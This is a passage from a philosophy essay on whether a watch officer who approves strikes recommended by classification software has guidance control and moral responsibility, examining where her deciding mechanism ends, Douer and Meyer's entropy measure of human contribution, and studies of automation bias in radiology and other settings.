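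### Owning a process one did not build

Ownership may seem an even more serious obstacle. The officer did not build the classifier, could not explain how it works, and may have first seen it on a two-day course, so it sounds odd to call a mechanism that contains it her own.

But she did not build her brain either, and she couldn't explain how it works. Fischer and Ravizza do not require an agent to understand a mechanism's inner workings. They also allow that something foreign can become a person's own. In one of their examples, Mary has always supported abortion rights until a surgeon secretly implants preferences that make her oppose them. The new preferences respond to reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza say that she is not responsible for acting on them at first. She may become responsible later, perhaps by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. The officer is in a better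 position than Mary because she knows about the software from the beginning.

Accepting a classifier differs from accepting a preference, though. Mary can feel her new preferences and think about whether they make sense, whereas the classifier runs on a server and the manufacturer can replace it overnight. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people who take responsibility for a kind of mechanism need not do so again for every action, so a small update need not matter. But if an update changed which vehicles the software treats as hostile, the officer might unknowingly be acting from a different kind of mechanism from the one she had accepted.

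How much the officer has to understand is a separate matter. Gentry's photographer may never have heard of the calculation that focuses his lens. He only has to know how to use the feature and have reasonable expectations of what it will do. Training could similarly teach the officer which vehicles the software tends to confuse, and in what light, without teaching her how the model works, at least if the manufacturer knows this.

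Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn ownership into tracing, which is easier to satisfy because the person with the required understanding could be a designer. The system might then be under meaningful human control even if the officer had never taken responsibility for the mechanism she acted from. But the officer herself has guidance control only if she has this understanding.

Earlier work by van den Hoven suggests when a person could be responsible for an outcome she can no longer prevent. A pilot is supposed to check his working environment before he enters it, or have someone check it for him, to make sure it will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and the system later leaves him no way to avoid a collision, he may be responsible because of that earlier failure. A drunk driver is responsible on similar grounds for an accident he was too drunk to prevent.

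The officer has the same sort of duty to learn about the software before her shift. But the duty doesn't show that the software is part of her deciding mechanism, because people also have a duty to check their inputs. An officer who relies on a scout, for example, ought to find out whether he can see properly.

If the officer promised to answer for whatever the software does, that would not be enough either. *Responsibility beyond Control*, a chapter that builds on Fischer and Ravizza, distinguishes having responsibility for something in the future from taking it. A new commander might take responsibility for a chaotic unit before he has any control over it, and we might admire him for doing so. In Fischer and Ravizza's sense, however, taking responsibility for a mechanism means having beliefs about oneself that fit the evidence. Signing a form that names her as the responsible person would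 not give the officer those beliefs or the evidence for them.

### The coin and the umbrella

People often rely on a device by adopting a rule in advance, which seems like a good way to take ownership of the device. In the coin-toss example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the coin a random decision-making system and use it to explain what it means to take responsibility for the mechanism by which one decides. This suggests that they see the coin as part of that mechanism.

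Suppose a doctor has one free bed and tosses a coin to decide which of two patients gets it. She knows what she is doing, so she seems to satisfy the ownership condition. But the coin would have landed the same way whatever was wrong with the patients. If it was part of her mechanism, that mechanism did not respond to reasons for preferring one patient to the other, and she lacked guidance control over who got the bed. She still controlled the decision to use a coin, which may have been fair if the patients' needs were equal. The input reading accounts for all of this equally well if we describe the toss as an input whose result she had decided to follow.

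Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, gives an example in which the device does respond to the facts. After getting drenched often enough, he decides to take an umbrella whenever a weather site predicts more than a 30% chance of rain. Each morning he checks his phone and acts accordingly. Williamson says he has delegated the final decision to a machine, or strictly speaking to the complex system of people and technology that produces the forecast. He also says that the technology has only mediated his own decision to rely on it, and that he is the one responsible if he leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked.

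The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The machine sounds like part of the deciding mechanism if it makes the final decision, but like a source of information if it only mediates a decision the user made when adopting the rule.

For this rule, the second description seems better. Williamson chose the figure of 30%, presumably by comparing the nuisance of carrying an umbrella with the nuisance of getting wet. The weather site plays no part in that comparison and only supplies a probability. He did the weighing and selecting when he adopted the rule, which settled how he would respond to that input. If we hold him and his rule fixed and vary the forecast, his behaviour changes in a sensible way.

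Suppose instead that he installs an app that estimates from his past behaviour how much he minds the rain. It shows only "take umbrella" or "leave umbrella", and he resolves to do whatever it shows. We can still describe this as a policy towards an input, the display, but we could describe reliance on almost anything in this way. For example, a commander's policy towards an autonomous weapon might be to let it fire at any target it selects.

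His rule no longer mentions rain. The app now compares getting wet with carrying an umbrella, and the argument from functions gives a reason to count the app as part of how he decides. He adopted a rule in both cases, so adopting a rule can't be what makes a device part of the mechanism. At most, by adopting the rule he comes to own a mechanism that includes the device for other reasons.

Williamson values explicit rules because he can evaluate and revise them, which also bears on ownership. With a rule, he can look back over a wet autumn and lower the threshold, but if he decided each morning by intuition, he would have nothing to evaluate. An officer whose rule is to approve strikes when the software reports at least 95% confidence can revise that figure in the same way. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends also has a rule, but it contains very little she could adjust.

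### When the operator contributes nothing

Suppose an engineer replaces the fully deferential officer with a relay that presses the approve button whenever "strike recommended" appears. The strikes would respond to the facts about each vehicle just as well as before. So even if the officer and the software together are responsive to reasons, it is hard to see how that could give her control, since the responsiveness would remain without her.

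Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise a similar problem when they compare a system that nobody has properly understood and endorsed to a manipulated or brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to her own. Yet a system can satisfy their tracking condition without responding to the operator's own reasons. That is sensible if we want to know whether the system is under human control. In the transplant case, the doctor may be applying priorities that a committee set years ago, so humans have still determined what counts. But it doesn't follow that the doctor has guidance control of her decision.

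Taylor's account of mechanisms makes the objection harder to avoid. Taylor treats a mechanism as a particular instance of the agent's general power to respond to reasons, which helps explain why a process that someone implants in an agent's brain is not the agent's own. The classifier does not exercise any of the officer's powers when it sorts vehicles.

A defender of the joint reading could reply that the objection asks for too much control at the moment of decision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, draws on the philosopher Sie's view of moral agency. On this view, responsible people must generally be able to recognise relevant reasons, respond appropriately within their roles, and answer for what they do through appraisal and feedback over time, but they do not need continuous conscious control. An officer who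 notices over several weeks that the labels get worse at dusk, and has the engineers correct this, has contributed to how the software responds tonight, even if she does nothing then except approve.

The reply shows that the officer can contribute before the approval, but not that she can skip contributing altogether. The relay would never have detected the problem at dusk.

Improving the joint mechanism can even reduce the human's share of control. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma about people who oversee AI systems in safety-critical work. Support that restricts what an overseer can do may make the work safer, but it weakens the causal connection between her actions and a possible crash, and in extreme cases it makes her a scapegoat. Suppose the watch officer's software began to block her approval whenever it detected a red cross. She and the software together would respond better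 to ambulances, but she would have less influence over whether a strike took place. If we measured her control by how well the two respond together, we would have to say it had increased.

The joint reading must therefore require that some of the responsiveness come from the operator. An officer who lets the label settle most cases but would refuse because of a child at the window meets this requirement. She relies on the software to respond to many facts that she would miss, but she also responds to some that it would miss. The fully deferential officer does not meet the requirement, although her case gave the joint reading much of its appeal. Counting the software as part of the mechanism explains how facts about the vehicle came to affect her approval, but it does not give her guidance control of that approval.

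## Tests for where the mechanism ends

Both sides can accept that the fully deferential officer responds to the vehicles only through the software, so this doesn't show where her mechanism ends. An investigator might learn more by looking at the job the software does and at the vehicles it never brought to the officer's attention. The investigator could also check how the officer's decisions respond when the facts change but the output stays the same, or when the output changes but the facts stay the same.

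### The job the aid does

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four kinds of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. This suggests a function test, by which an aid is part of the deciding mechanism if it selects the action and an input if it only acquires or analyses information.

Under this test, software that shows the watch officer only the label "hostile" is an input to her decision, because it has acquired and analysed information but has not selected an action. If it also displays "strike recommended", it has selected an action and is part of the mechanism.

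The test is hard to apply because people can use the same output in different ways. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) gives the example of a medical system that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. A doctor who takes this as evidence still has to choose between removing the mole, monitoring it and leaving it alone. If she takes it as a recommendation to operate, she has handed that choice to the system, even though the output is the same. Similarly, if an officer's rules permit a strike on anything hostile, and she always strikes when they permit it, she has nothing left to choose once she reads the system's "hostile" label.

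Some systems are hard to classify even before anyone reads their output. Zeiser describes a neural network that predicts which therapy other physicians would choose for a breast cancer patient, based on those physicians' past decisions. Predicting what physicians will do is a kind of analysis, but the network's developers say a physician can interpret its probabilities as recommendation scores.

A descriptive label can also depend on judgements about what matters. Engineers often model a classifier with signal detection theory, in which the classifier reports a target when the evidence passes a threshold. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply this theory to a weapon system that sorts targets from things that resemble them. The best threshold is

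β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

where p is the proportion of targets, V_TN and V_FP are the values of rightly sparing and wrongly striking something that is not a target, and V_TP and V_FN are the values of striking and missing a target. The second fraction therefore compares the cost of a wrongful strike with the cost of a missed target. The classifier should report a target only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from something else.

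Suppose half the vehicles are targets, so that the first fraction is 1. If the designers think a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, β is 10, and a vehicle must be about 91% likely to be a target before the software labels it "hostile". If they think the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The officer sees the same label in either case. She may think that she alone is weighing civilian lives against military advantage, but the designers did some of that weighing when they set the threshold.

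None of this makes the scheme useless for its original purpose of helping designers decide which functions to automate and how far. Wickens (2017) still defends its usefulness in design in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. But the scheme can't be used to determine whose mechanism a function belongs to, because a human adviser can select an action without becoming part of the commander's mechanism.

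### What the operator is able to change

A more formal approach is to ask how the operator's answer can change the machine's output. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the machine as a program that pauses to take answers from a person. They call a pause a real query if different answers can lead to different possible outputs. Stopping the program does not count as an output.

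They distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as the example. If the planner offers one route for the driver to accept or reject, there is no real query, and they call this trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, there is a single real query at the end, and they call this endpoint action. If the driver and the planner work out the route together, from the time of departure to the number of stops, they call this involved interaction.

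Under this classification, an officer who can only approve or refuse a recommended strike is doing trivial monitoring. If the console also lets her strike a vehicle that the software has cleared, she can choose between two outputs, and her role becomes endpoint action. Yet the power to refuse would have been enough to save the family. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, so "trivial" describes only her effect on the computation.

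Their classification is useful for determining whether an organisation has given the operator any real influence. It is less useful for understanding the mechanism by which she decides, because a careful officer and a careless one at the same console are classified the same way. Even two ways of asking for the same information can be nearly equivalent as computations but feel completely different to a person. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a planner could ask a driver twenty yes-or-no questions, or ask him to choose once from a menu of every combination of answers, which would have more than a million entries.

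### Changing the facts and changing the output

The other tests use the operator's behaviour. Suppose half the vehicles on the road are lawful targets, and the software correctly classifies 90% of the lawful targets and 90% of the other vehicles. It shows the operator every vehicle with the output "strike" or "no strike", and she can approve or refuse a strike in either case.

Operator A approves 95% of the vehicles marked "strike" and 5% of those marked "no strike", whether or not they are lawful targets. Operator B also looks at the video feed. She approves 95% of lawful targets and 20% of unlawful ones when they are marked "strike", and 80% and 5% when they are marked "no strike". Operator C tosses a coin for each vehicle.

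In the facts test, we hold the output fixed and compare how often an operator approves lawful and unlawful targets. In the output test, we hold the kind of vehicle fixed and compare how often she approves when the output is "strike" and when it is "no strike".

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference the facts make after "strike" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Difference the output makes for lawful targets | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0 |
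| Lawful targets struck | 86% | 93.5% | 50% |
| Unlawful targets struck | 14% | 6.5% | 50% |

The facts test distinguishes B from A, because B's approvals depend on what is on the road even when the software's output is the same. Once A has read the output, nothing about the vehicle affects her decision. If some of the responsiveness must come from the operator, as argued in the previous section, only B meets that requirement.

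An operator can score zero on the facts test and still be thinking carefully. On a dark night when the feed shows nothing, B would have only the output to go on, so her approvals would look like A's even if she considered the output as carefully as ever. So we also need to know what evidence was available to her.

Past approvals may also be a poor guide because the unlawful vehicles marked "strike" are the ones the software got wrong, and they may be unusually confusing for people too. A better experiment would show B the same scene twice in a simulator, with the same software output, and add a red cross to the vehicle the second time. Varying one fact at a time would also help, since an officer might reliably notice red crosses but miss children.

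The example also makes the right decision simpler than it often is. The law may permit a strike on a lawful target without requiring one. Kozlovski discusses cases of "reasons underdetermination", in which the relevant reasons don't make any one action rationally preferable. Suppose a lawful target has stopped near a village. Striking it would endanger a few civilians, and letting it go would endanger a few soldiers. An officer who understood this might reasonably decide either way, so we couldn't conclude from a refusal that she had failed to respond to the reasons for striking.

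The output test seems to bear more directly on the software's role, since A's approvals depend almost entirely on the software. But a trusted scout's report or an order from her commander could make just as large a difference. Mutual manipulability, a criterion from philosophy of science, would require a part and the whole to influence each other, but the classifier labels the vehicle the same way whatever the officer does next.

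The figures show how much each operator depends on the software, but a large dependence is compatible with both readings. One might combine the two tests and say that the software is part of A's mechanism and an input to B's. A defender of the input reading can reply, as with the fully deferential officer, that A's own mechanism consists of acting on the software's outputs.

### Measuring the human contribution

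Douer and Meyer propose a single number for the human's share in what a person and a machine do together. They base it on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit because both outcomes are equally likely, while an event with a 95% chance has an entropy of about 0.29 bits.

Write X for the operator's action and Y for the aid's output. In a system where the operator has the final word, they define her responsibility as

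Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here H(X) is the total uncertainty about her action, H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about her action that remains once we know the output, and H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about her action and the output together. The measure is 0 if the output completely determines her action, and 1 if her action is statistically independent of the output. The companion paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y) in the last version of the formula, which appears to be a misprint.

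All three operators approve half the vehicles overall, so H(X) is 1 bit for each. Knowing the output lets us predict A's action with 95% confidence, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. B approves 87.5% of the vehicles marked "strike", because nine in ten of those are lawful targets and she approves nearly all lawful targets. She approves 12.5% of the vehicles marked "no strike", so about 0.54 bits remain for her. Knowing the output doesn't help us predict C's action. The measure is therefore 0.29 for A, 0.54 for B and 1 for C.

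The coin tosser gets the highest possible score for human contribution, though her decisions don't depend on either the software or the vehicles. A large human contribution can therefore consist entirely of noise. So can a small one, such as A's 0.29, which comes entirely from departing from the output at random. If A had followed the output every time, she would have scored 0 and struck 10% of the unlawful targets instead of 14%.

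Douer and Meyer set out to measure causal responsibility, so this doesn't refute them. They assume that meaningful human control requires some causal contribution, which can be true even if that contribution isn't enough for control. When they apply the model to weapons, they also assume a rational operator who uses the information well, which rules out C. But the general formula doesn't include that assumption, and they say it can measure the level of meaningful human involvement. C shows that it can't do this unless we check separately that the operator responds to reasons.

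The score can also be too low for operators who are good at their job. Imagine a fourth officer who never looks at the software's output and is right about every vehicle. She scores about 0.47, less than B, even though the software has no influence on her, which would suggest a score of 1. Her actions and the output agree 90% of the time because both follow the facts, and the formula counts this agreement as dependence.

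Douer and Meyer state that the measure approaches 1 as the automation's ability to tell targets from other things becomes very small relative to the human's. That is plausible if the automation gets worse until its output carries no information. It does not hold if the human improves without limit while the automation stays fairly good, as the fourth officer's case shows. The measure describes how well the output predicts her actions. To find out whether the output caused them, we have to change the output and see whether her actions change.

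Within its limits, the model is a useful warning that adding a person doesn't guarantee control. In Douer and Meyer's main example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the human and the designers agree on how serious each kind of error is. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the human, her responsibility falls below 20%. In the model, having to authorise a strike makes her no more responsible than being able to abort one, because time is left out and she gets the same information either way.

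The results also depend on whose values the system uses. If the system is three times as sensitive as the human but applies the same preferences, she scores less than 10%. Her score rises to 40–50% when her threshold for action is more than ten times larger or smaller than the system's. An officer who cares much more about civilians than the designers did has good reason not to follow the system's output, even if its detection is better than hers.

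### Vehicles the operator never sees

So far, the software has shown the operator every vehicle. A real system might show only those it marks "strike", because nobody has time to look at the rest. The filtering test therefore covers the cases the software doesn't show her, and is meant to identify who determined their outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass, half of them lawful targets. The software shows 500 of them to the operator, of which 450 are lawful targets and 50 are not. If B is on duty, she approves strikes on 10 of the 50 unlawful targets and refuses the other 40. Of the 490 unlawful targets that escape, B spared 40, and the software never showed her the other 450.

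It also hides 50 lawful targets. If one of these later attacks the friendly position, investigators may ask why B let it go, but she never decided anything about it. Even a thorough review of her approvals and refusals would miss this.

The entropy measure can change a lot depending on whether we count the hidden vehicles. If we count only the vehicles on the screen, the output is always "strike", so knowing it doesn't help us predict what an operator will do. A and B both score 1, the maximum. If we count all the vehicles and treat the hidden ones as not struck, A scores about 0.14 and B about 0.27. A's score drops this much even though she hasn't changed what she does with any vehicle.

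Filtering is probably more familiar in offices. Zeiser imagines a recruiter called Susan, who uses an AI system to rank applications and recommend promising candidates. Suppose 400 people apply and Susan reads only the top 20. She may choose carefully among those 20 and be able to defend her choice. But if the person in 300th place asks why she turned him down, she would have to say that she never considered him. The software seems to have done part of the selecting.

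Yet a filter doesn't have to be part of the deciding mechanism. The camera in the operations room shows one road and not another, and a scout reports only what he thinks worth reporting. Filtering is also irrelevant to some harms. The software showed the officer the family's vehicle, so the vehicles it hid don't explain why she approved that strike. The test is most useful for explaining an omission or the whole pattern of decisions.

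### Looking for a purely human decision

All these tests assume that we can find the operator's decision and then examine how the aid relates to it. Crompton (2021) warns in *The decision-point-dilemma* that decision support can greatly influence its users' decisions. Zeiser takes up her point that this may make purely human "decision-points" hard to identify.

B's record shows why this is hard even with perfect statistics. Of 100 unlawful vehicles marked "strike", she approves strikes on 20. Assuming that vehicles marked "strike" and "no strike" are otherwise alike, she would have approved five if the same 100 had been marked "no strike". If advice against a strike never causes her to approve one, the output made the difference in 15 of the 20 wrongful approvals, and she would have made the other five anyway.

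For 100 lawful targets marked "strike", the output makes the difference in only 15 of her 95 approvals. The software therefore plays a larger part in her mistaken strikes than in her correct ones. But if the family's vehicle was one of the 20 wrongful approvals, the record doesn't show whether it was one of the 15 or one of the five. B may not know either, because she saw the output before she finished deciding.

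Asking the human decision-maker to record her own view before seeing the output would let an investigator see whether she then changed it. Machines would still have influenced that first view, because she formed it from a video feed and perhaps after months of working with the software. And if the output gives her reason to change her mind, her first view isn't the decision that matters.

It is also hard to find where the mechanism ends because the software's contribution is not purely mechanical. Meyer (2024) points out that algorithmic decision support involves a series of human decisions, most of them largely unspecified. People decide which tasks to use it for and make further choices while developing and deploying it. In the watch officer's case, a ministry chose to buy the software, designers set the threshold for "hostile", and a commander decided what she should do with the label.

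A blog post on Machine Learning for Science (2021) suggests paying less attention to the technology and more to whoever commissioned the chain of technological action. That is good advice for an inquiry that might otherwise stop at the last person to press a button. The ministry decided to use the software on many vehicles, but the inquiry still needs to assess the officer because she decided to approve a strike on this one.

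Breaking the work into smaller exchanges may make the problem worse. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a person gains more insight into what a machine is doing when it sends her more real queries, because each one reveals something about that stage of the computation. They also find that this makes it harder to say who is responsible for the result. For example, the officer might reject one sensor's reading and, after the software revises its estimate, narrow the search area before it recommends a strike. She would understand this recommendation better than a bare label, but no single moment would separate the software's work from hers.

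Someone can have decided even when we can't say who. People who plan a holiday together often can't say which of them chose the destination, but they still chose it. Requiring a purely human decision is too strict, because it would also rule out many decisions that people make after listening to others. Guidance control is compatible with outside influence, but to apply it we have to say how far the officer's own mechanism extends.

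### Degrees and different questions

Since the operators differ by degrees, the boundary might also be a matter of degree. The software could then be mostly part of A's mechanism and only slightly part of B's. Zeiser suggests something similar about attributability, the sense of responsibility in which a decision expresses a person's own values. A decision may be more or less attributable to someone, depending on how much she unknowingly outsources value judgements to the system and how well its values match hers.

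This is plausible for attributability, since an officer may share the designers' view about civilians but not their view about damage to buildings. It is harder to apply to the boundary of a mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza's test holds the mechanism fixed, and we can't hold the software half fixed, because the imagined scenarios either include ones in which it mislabels an ambulance or they don't. It makes more sense to settle where the mechanism ends first, and then say that its responsiveness comes in degrees.

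Where we draw the mechanism's boundary might depend on what we want to explain. Suppose a general wants to know whether a unit's strikes over the past month distinguished fighters from civilians. The officer and the software worked together on those strikes, so the general should hold both fixed while considering how different vehicles would have fared. If the software usually spares ambulances, that is a fact about how the unit fights, and it would be odd to leave it out on the grounds that the software is only an input to an officer.

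An inquiry into the officer's own control, by contrast, is meant to establish what she could have recognised and done when the label was wrong. It should therefore hold only her dispositions fixed and include scenarios with misleading labels, which makes the label an input for this purpose. Whether somebody set the threshold for "hostile" too low is a separate question that requires examining the designers' decisions. Neither the general nor those investigating the officer have to treat those decisions as part of her mechanism.

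Contrary to an obvious objection, the proposal does not make responsibility depend on what an investigator is interested in. If the officer lacked control when she approved the strike, asking a different question doesn't change that. The general and the inquiry are assessing different things, and the answer to each question does not depend on who asks it. A unit can distinguish civilians well because of its software, even if an officer in it would approve anything the software recommended.

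A defender of the joint reading might object that this concedes everything that matters to the input reading, since the debate was about the officer's responsibility. The objection has some force for a single approval by an officer who had no part in choosing or maintaining the software, but less if the inquiry covers her conduct over several months. The officer who had the engineers correct the labels at dusk, for example, had some control over how the software responded on later nights. To assess that control, the inquiry has to include the software's responses among the things she could have changed, even though it treats tonight's label as an input to tonight's decision.

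## What automation bias does to the operator's own judgement

Even if tonight's label was an input to the officer's decision, we don't know what she did with it. Psychologists have found that people often follow an automated output even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency they call automation bias.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error (van Zyl, 2026, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*). In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. The watch officer commits the first kind if she approves "strike recommended" while a red cross is visible on her video feed. She commits the second if gunmen drive up in full view of the camera and she does nothing because the software has not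 labelled their vehicle. She could have noticed the gunmen, unlike vehicles that a filter hides from her.

### Bias and justified trust

An operator can follow a wrong output without being biased. Suppose an officer relies on a label with a good record on a dark night, when the feed shows nothing. She has no contrary evidence to neglect, so if the label is wrong, she was unlucky.

Counting wrong approvals doesn't reveal automation bias. If the software is more accurate than the officer, she will make fewer errors by always following it, even though she will get some vehicles wrong that she would have got right alone. Those errors result from a sensible policy, unless she disregarded something she saw that could have shown her the software was wrong.

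Good aids help the people who follow them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Radiologists who ignored the system for fear of automation bias would have missed some of those cancers.

An experiment can demonstrate bias only if the participants had contrary evidence they could have used. Ideally, it also includes a record of how they would have decided without the aid, which several of the best-known experiments lack.

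### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

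These drops are large, but automation bias may not explain all of them. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave them some reason to trust the system.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without the AI's marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. The very experienced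 radiologists in the mammography experiment also did much worse when the suggestions were wrong.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases must have been about 28 points. Because all the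 doctors had access to recommendations, the trial doesn't show how either group would have done without them.

Omission errors can be just as serious. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also fixated on these cases less often and for less time.

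Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading a particular task to a tool such as a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts people towards a quick wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback on each puzzle did not eliminate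 the pattern.

Press coverage concentrated on a more dramatic figure from the same research. Kyle Orland reported in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The 15-point loss is much smaller than these figures might suggest, probably in part because people often fail these puzzles without help, and someone who would have failed anyway scores no worse by accepting the chatbot's mistake.

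### Weaker effects and the opposite error

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, did not find that people deferred more to AI than to humans. They showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, which was wrong half the time. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI system, and others believed it came from humans. On average, the AI group agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. The other group agreed with 30.2 and 16.7, and the difference was not statistically significant.

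Pearson and colleagues conclude that the participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful, but the figures don't really support this. Another group had earlier achieved 67% accuracy on this sort of task without guidance. Someone who judged the faces that accurately and ignored the guidance would still agree with about 27 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. The AI group agreed with about four more of the correct pieces than that and five more of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have swayed them about equally whether it was right or wrong, though it changed only around a tenth of their answers. When they agreed with wrong guidance, they would probably have made the same mistake without it about three quarters of the time.

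People can also rely too little on an accurate system. A joint statement by several radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for the opposite of automation bias, when people reject the information an algorithm gives them. This may have happened in a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. As Sánchez notes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have distrusted good answers or asked poor questions, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

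Operators don't always favour a machine's advice. The Copenhagen dispatchers mostly ignored a system that recognised more cardiac arrests than they did. An officer who approved a wrong recommendation was not necessarily biased towards the machine, even if many people are.

### Three explanations of a biased approval

Suppose the watch officer did show automation bias. A red cross was visible on the feed, the label was "hostile", and she approved the strike. We can describe how she came to approve it in at least three ways.

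The operator may have given the label too much weight. She noticed a red shape on the side of the vehicle, wondered whether it was a cross or an advertisement, and let the label settle the question when she should have treated it as only one piece of evidence. In that case, she was still using her ordinary practical reasoning, but she reasoned badly.

After hundreds of correct labels, she may instead have pressed the button out of a habit of agreeing, without considering whether this one was correct. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that students who repeatedly hand problems over to generative AI develop a fast response that bypasses deliberate thought, and that trust speeds up the process. The officer's habit would be a mechanism inside her head, but a different kind from practical reasoning.

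The officer and the software may instead have formed a single mechanism, with the fault in the part that classified the vehicle. Shaw and Nave propose a similar psychological theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3 that operates outside the brain and describe it as an active participant in cognition, more than a tool.

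The choice of explanation affects the result of Fischer and Ravizza's test, because the test holds fixed the kind of mechanism that actually operated. If the officer was reasoning and overweighted the label, we imagine her reasoning in other circumstances. She may well refuse when the cross is larger or the light is better, and if so, she had guidance control and made a mistake. If she acted from habit, we hold the habit fixed, and she approves however large the cross is. She might have refused if she had stopped to think, but that doesn't count because thinking would have been a different mechanism. If she and the software formed one mechanism, we also hold the classifier fixed, and the result depends largely on how it labels other vehicles with red crosses.

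Ownership is also harder to establish for a habit, because people may not know how much they rely on an aid. In the experiment with faces, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. They overestimated their reliance, but an officer with a habit of agreeing might underestimate hers. On Fischer's account, she needs evidence-based beliefs about her own agency, and if she sincerely thinks she checks every vehicle, she has a false belief about how she decides. She may still have taken responsibility for acting from habit in general, as most adults presumably have.

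### Telling the explanations apart

If the officer overweights the label, her behaviour should change gradually. She should refuse more often as the contrary evidence gets stronger, and follow the software less once she learns its record is poor. She should be able to say what she saw and why it didn't persuade her. The readers of brain scans fit this description fairly well. The AI's false marks shifted their ratings along the whole scale of suspicion, as one would expect if a mark added to the other evidence. The small effect of the guidance about faces also suggests that the participants were still making up their own minds.

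A habit of agreeing should be less sensitive to the strength of the contrary evidence and should grow with repetition. An experiment that varies the facts while holding the system's output fixed would help test this, particularly if it also recorded whether the officer looked at the feed. The mammography readers' shorter gaze is consistent with a habit but isn't conclusive, because a radiologist who reasonably trusts a system might also choose to spend less time on the images it clears, and would then miss the same cancers.

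Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, provide better evidence of something like a habit. Their participants judged whether images of fictitious tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. An apparent AI system labelled each of the first 60 samples, and it was wrong about all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light, although the participants could see the cells for themselves. In the first of three experiments, with 175 students, those who had received no information about the system's accuracy misclassified 29% of these ten samples, and they made more errors on the later ones than on the earlier ones. Yet when asked how often the AI had been wrong, they estimated 22% on average, fairly close to the true 17%. So they hadn't overestimated its reliability, which is the most obvious reason to give a label too much weight. But they might not have noticed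 which samples it got wrong.

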